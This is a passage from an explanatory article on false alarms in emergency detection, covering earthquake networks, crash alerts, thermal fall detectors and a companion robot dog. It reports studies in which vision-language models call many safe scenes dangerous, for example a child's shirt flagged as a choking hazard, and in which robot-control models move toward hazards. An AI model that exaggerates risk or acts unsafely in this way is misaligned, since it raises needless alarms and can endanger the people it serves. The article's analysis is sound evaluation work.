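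Purpose-built networks can fail too. ShakeAlert, the American earthquake warning system, sent its first false warning after a malfunctioning station caused problems with its data, according to a news report on Rep. Kevin Mullin's website. The system should have discarded the data but didn't.

A coaster train is a harder problem because its jolts are real and every phone on board records them. Agreement among the phones shows only that something shook the whole train, which happens on every ride. If software treated a dozen riders' phones as independent and multiplied the odds of a crash by just 10 for each one, it would wrongly raise the odds by a factor of a trillion. Similarly, when a phone and a watch on the same skier agree, they can rule out a dropped phone but not a harmless tumble.

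Agreement among devices can be evidence that nothing is wrong. When many homes send Amazon the same recording of the word "Alexa", the likely cause is a broadcast. The likelihood ratio for such agreement compares how often emergencies affect many devices at once with how often harmless events do.

For rollercoasters, repetition may be a better clue. The next train produces the same jolts at the same spot a few minutes later, whereas car crashes rarely repeat this way. A server could therefore treat a crash as less likely when reports keep arriving from one place at regular intervals. But a motorway pile-up in fog can also produce several crashes at one spot within minutes, so the server would need further evidence before dismissing the reports.

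### Asking people nearby

Google also invites people who search for information about an earthquake to answer a short survey on whether they felt it. After the April 2025 earthquake, 239,779 people in the affected area replied within five hours, and 231,710 of them (96.6%) said they had felt it, according to Mousavi and colleagues.

The result is strong confirmation, although people who feel nothing have little reason to search. It also arrives too late to prevent a false alert, since an earthquake warning has to go out within seconds. Google uses the answers to verify detections afterwards.

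Before calling an ambulance, a phone that detects a crash could prompt other phones within 50 metres, "Is someone hurt near you?" At a busy resort, one reply from a skier who can see the fall might be more informative than any sensor reading. No published trial of this seems to exist, and skiers who miss their own phones' warnings would probably miss this one too. On an empty slope, where a lone skier most needs the automatic call, a lack of replies would be little evidence of a false alarm. The prompt would also reveal to strangers that somebody nearby may be injured and unable to move.

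### When a general model judges the scene

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. In principle, it could use clues that an accelerometer can't detect, such as ski boots, a film crew or a mannequin.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) tested 17 such models on 100 pairs of computer-generated images. Each pair showed an emergency and a similar but harmless scene, such as a person receiving CPR and a class practising on a mannequin. When asked whether each situation looked dangerous or safe, the models recognised 70–100% of the emergencies but also called 31–96% of the safe scenes dangerous. Four of the models showed the same tendency in a smaller test on 25 pairs of real photographs.

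All 17 models failed on the same seven safe images. These included a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen and a flood on a poster, the visual equivalents of someone saying "Alexa" on television. But 88% to 98% of errors, depending on the model, came from exaggerating the risk in a scene the model had perceived correctly. For example, one model warned that a child's shirt could be a choking hazard.

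The researchers then told four of the models to choose "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk. False alarms fell, but the models missed more emergencies.

Choi and colleagues report that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet mistook 38–42% of safe scenes for emergencies, but the precision and recall they give for the same models imply 54–66%, so the true rates are uncertain. Newer models have since replaced all three. The test used only emergencies and safe scenes chosen to resemble them, so a camera in an ordinary living room should raise false alarms much less often.

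Newer models still misjudge danger, both by flagging safe scenes and by approving dangerous ones. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three models on 60 pairs of images. The models correctly answered a question about what the images showed for 48 to 51 pairs, but correctly judged safety for only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model called an unsafe image safe, it had perceived the hazard, so a sharper camera would do little to prevent such errors.

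*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) traces false alarms on construction sites to objects that usually occur together. A worker and a lorry in one picture might therefore set off a warning even when they are far apart. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, point out that a choice between safe and unsafe can't show whether a model recognises danger or just reacts to something odd. A model that reacts to oddness could flag a person in a dinosaur costume but miss a pan left on a hot stove.

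Models also recognise some settings better than others. Zhao, Chu and Yi (2025) tested several on pictures of fire and found that they recognised well-known Western festivals but were worse at recognising less familiar events. A home camera that relied on such a model might raise no alarm for a bonfire on Guy Fawkes Night but raise a false one for another community's celebration.

### A thermal camera in an occupied home

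Junca and Junca counted false alarms over days of ordinary life, which makes their thermal test the most relevant to alarms in daily use. The prototype has a heat camera, a microphone and a simple gate that reacts to movement and sound. When the gate opens, the system sends a short clip to Gemini 3.8 Flash and asks whether someone has fallen. If the model answers yes, the system asks aloud whether the person is all right.

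The laboratory part of the test used a public collection of staged falls by six adults, recorded at 32 by 24 pixels. The home part covered eight days in September 2026 in a bedroom with a desk, recorded at 160 by 120 pixels with sound. It included 76 hours of ordinary living, from which the gate produced 395 clips.

The table compares the model with two conventional detectors that the researchers built from the laboratory data. One is a hand-written rule based on how far a warm shape drops, and the other is a trained classifier. The laboratory column shows results for two people whose falls were not used to develop any of the detectors.

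| Detector | Laboratory falls detected | Falls in view at home | Falls out of view at home | False alarms at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, original instructions | 69% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 15 | None in 395 clips |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, one sentence removed | 83% | 9 of 9 | 13 of 15 | None in 73 clips |
| Hand-written rule | 94% | 7 of 9 | 13 of 15 | 23.9 per day |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 6 of 9 | 8 of 15 | 14.2 per day |

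Each conventional detector had wrongly flagged only about 1% of the harmless clips in the laboratory, but at home they would have raised an intolerable number of false alarms. The general model raised far fewer during everyday activity, even though nobody had trained it on that room.

The model raised no false alarms in 76 hours, but its true rate could still be as high as 1.2 a day. The researchers left out an afternoon of testing on which the model reported a fall when someone dropped behind the bed and came back on all fours. Including it would make one false alarm in 80 hours. The two researchers founded the company developing the prototype and staged the home falls with members of their team.

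The sentence they removed had told the model not to count a person who goes out of view as having fallen. They had written it for a camera behind a bed, after an earlier version reported deliberate lie-downs on the floor as falls. Elsewhere, the model applied the instruction too literally. When somebody collapsed at the edge of the picture, the model described the collapse but, citing the instruction, did not count it as a fall. Without the sentence, the model detected all nine visible falls but also reported both deliberate lie-downs.

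A software update can change the results as much as a new instruction does. Given identical instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 86% of the laboratory falls, version 3.7 detected 80% and version 3.8 detected 69%. None raised a false alarm on the harmless clips. The newer versions reported falls less readily, so a care company that updated its model without retesting it could miss more falls without knowing.

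### A robot that asks "Are you okay?"

Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, describe a robot dog that keeps an older person company and checks on them when something seems wrong. They built it on the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Software looks for four cues, each with a weight:

| Cue | What the software looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | The body drops a long way within 1.2 seconds | 0.55 |
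| Distress | A phrase such as "I feel dizzy" | 0.50 |
| Lying | The body is low and horizontal for 5 seconds | 0.35 |
| Closed eyes | The eyes stay shut for 5 seconds | 0.25 |

The system adds up the weights of the cues that are present, to a maximum of 1. If the total is 0.5 or more, the robot stops, raises its body, switches a light to yellow and asks, "Are you okay?" The person then has 60 seconds to answer. A total of 0.7 shortens the wait to 40 seconds, and 0.9 shortens it to 20. Lying down or having closed eyes is also enough on its own to start a 60-second check. If the person asks for help or the time runs out, the robot sounds an alarm and the system alerts other devices in the home. The system can also email or text chosen contacts.

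Someone dozing in a chair has closed eyes and may not hear the robot's question, so the robot would raise a false alarm after a minute. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping the full 60-second wait when a person is lying down with closed eyes. They also suggest repeating the question and considering the time of day or whether the person is on a bed or sofa. These checks would prevent many false alarms, but a rule that ignored anyone lying in bed at night would miss people who have strokes there.

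After a fall, new cues can shorten the robot's countdown, but nothing the camera detects can lengthen or cancel it. The person has to say "okay" or press a button. If someone trips, gets up and walks into the garden without hearing the question, the alarm still goes off. This protects someone who gets up and collapses again, but it causes more false alarms.

It handles repeated alarms more carefully. After an "okay", it ignores the same condition, such as lying on the sofa, until it ends. A new fall still starts a new check. A similar rule would suit a phone whose owner has just dismissed an alert.

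Meng and colleagues ran 105 automated trials and 25 physical ones, in which one researcher acted out the cues. The trials confirmed that the countdowns work as designed, but did not measure how often the robot would raise a false alarm in a home or miss a real emergency. The score is not a probability, and it counts related cues separately. Almost anyone who falls is then lying down for a moment, so lying down adds less new information than its weight implies.

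### Looking again, and what it costs

A robot could drive around the bed, look from the other side and speak from a metre away, while a phone in a padded pocket can only wait for an answer. In the thermal test, 15 falls ended out of the camera's view, and the model with its original instructions detected none of them. A second view might have been enough to detect most of them.

Suppose the first camera gives a 10% chance of an emergency, or odds of 1 to 9. The robot moves and sees a person motionless on the floor, which is 20 times as likely in an emergency as otherwise. The odds rise to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. Another picture from the original position would add almost no information.

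In these tests, the robot dog's camera is separate from its body, about 1.2 metres from the person, and the robot can't yet find its own way to someone in an emergency. Meng and colleagues plan to mount a camera on the robot and enable it to navigate to the person.

Detecting danger also doesn't guarantee a sensible response. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) showed about 1,500 videos of developing hazards to three models that control robots. The models' internal activity changed as harm approached, though much of the change reflected movement in the picture. In most cases, the first action they chose was to move towards the danger. A robot checking on someone can be right to move closer, but only if it has a reason to and can do so safely.

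A robot that moves at half a metre per second needs 20 seconds to cross 10 metres for a second look, the same time Apple added to its crash countdown. Interpreting the video adds to the delay, since Gemini 3.8 Flash took a median of 21 seconds to judge a home clip and more than 74 seconds for one clip in ten. A robot could avoid some of this delay by alerting a relative at once and sending an update after its second look.

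The loss of privacy is also measurable. A heat camera hides faces, and coarser images hide more detail but make falls harder to detect. In the laboratory, Gemini's detection rate dropped from 69% at 32 by 24 pixels to 34% at 8 by 6. The home prototype also sends speech to Google's computers. The robot dog's software analyses pictures and sound locally and keeps neither, but its camera can follow someone into the bathroom, which is intrusive even with local processing.

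### Which design lessons hold up

The best-supported lesson is to measure false alarms where people will use the device. The thermal test is direct evidence for this, because detectors that looked excellent in a laboratory raised 14 to 24 false alarms a day in a bedroom. The contrast between roads and ski slopes also supports it.

Good evidence also supports combining data from many devices when their errors are mostly independent and a real event leaves a pattern that the software can check. The earthquake alerts meet both conditions, and their few known failures had shared causes. Errors from devices on the same coaster train are not independent.

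There is weaker evidence for keeping the rules about a particular room out of a model's instructions. Junca and Junca suggest asking the model only for observations, such as where the person ended up, and applying the rules in separate software that accounts for the camera's position. Their result supports this approach well, but they did not test putting the rules in the model's instructions.

Park maps, lift ride records, questions to bystanders and a second check by a robot could each supply useful evidence about the setting, but none seems to have been tested on real emergencies in a published trial.

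A serious argument against adding all of these checks is that each one can block real emergencies, as a fall detector's fixed limits can. Five independent checks that each let through 95% of real emergencies would together let through only 77%. Weighing the checks together is safer than requiring an alert to pass every one, but a check that lowers the estimated odds of an emergency will still sometimes block a true alert.

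Whether that is worthwhile depends on the setting. In the made-up example, if a missed emergency is 1,000 times as bad as a false call, a check on the slope does more good than harm when it blocks false alerts at more than twice the rate at which it blocks true ones. On the road, where there are far fewer false alerts to prevent, it has to block them at more than about 200 times the rate. Even a check that stopped every false alert on the road would do more harm than good if it blocked more than about one true alert in 200. To be 95% confident that a check stayed below that limit, engineers would have to test it on about 600 real crashes and find that it blocked none of the alerts.
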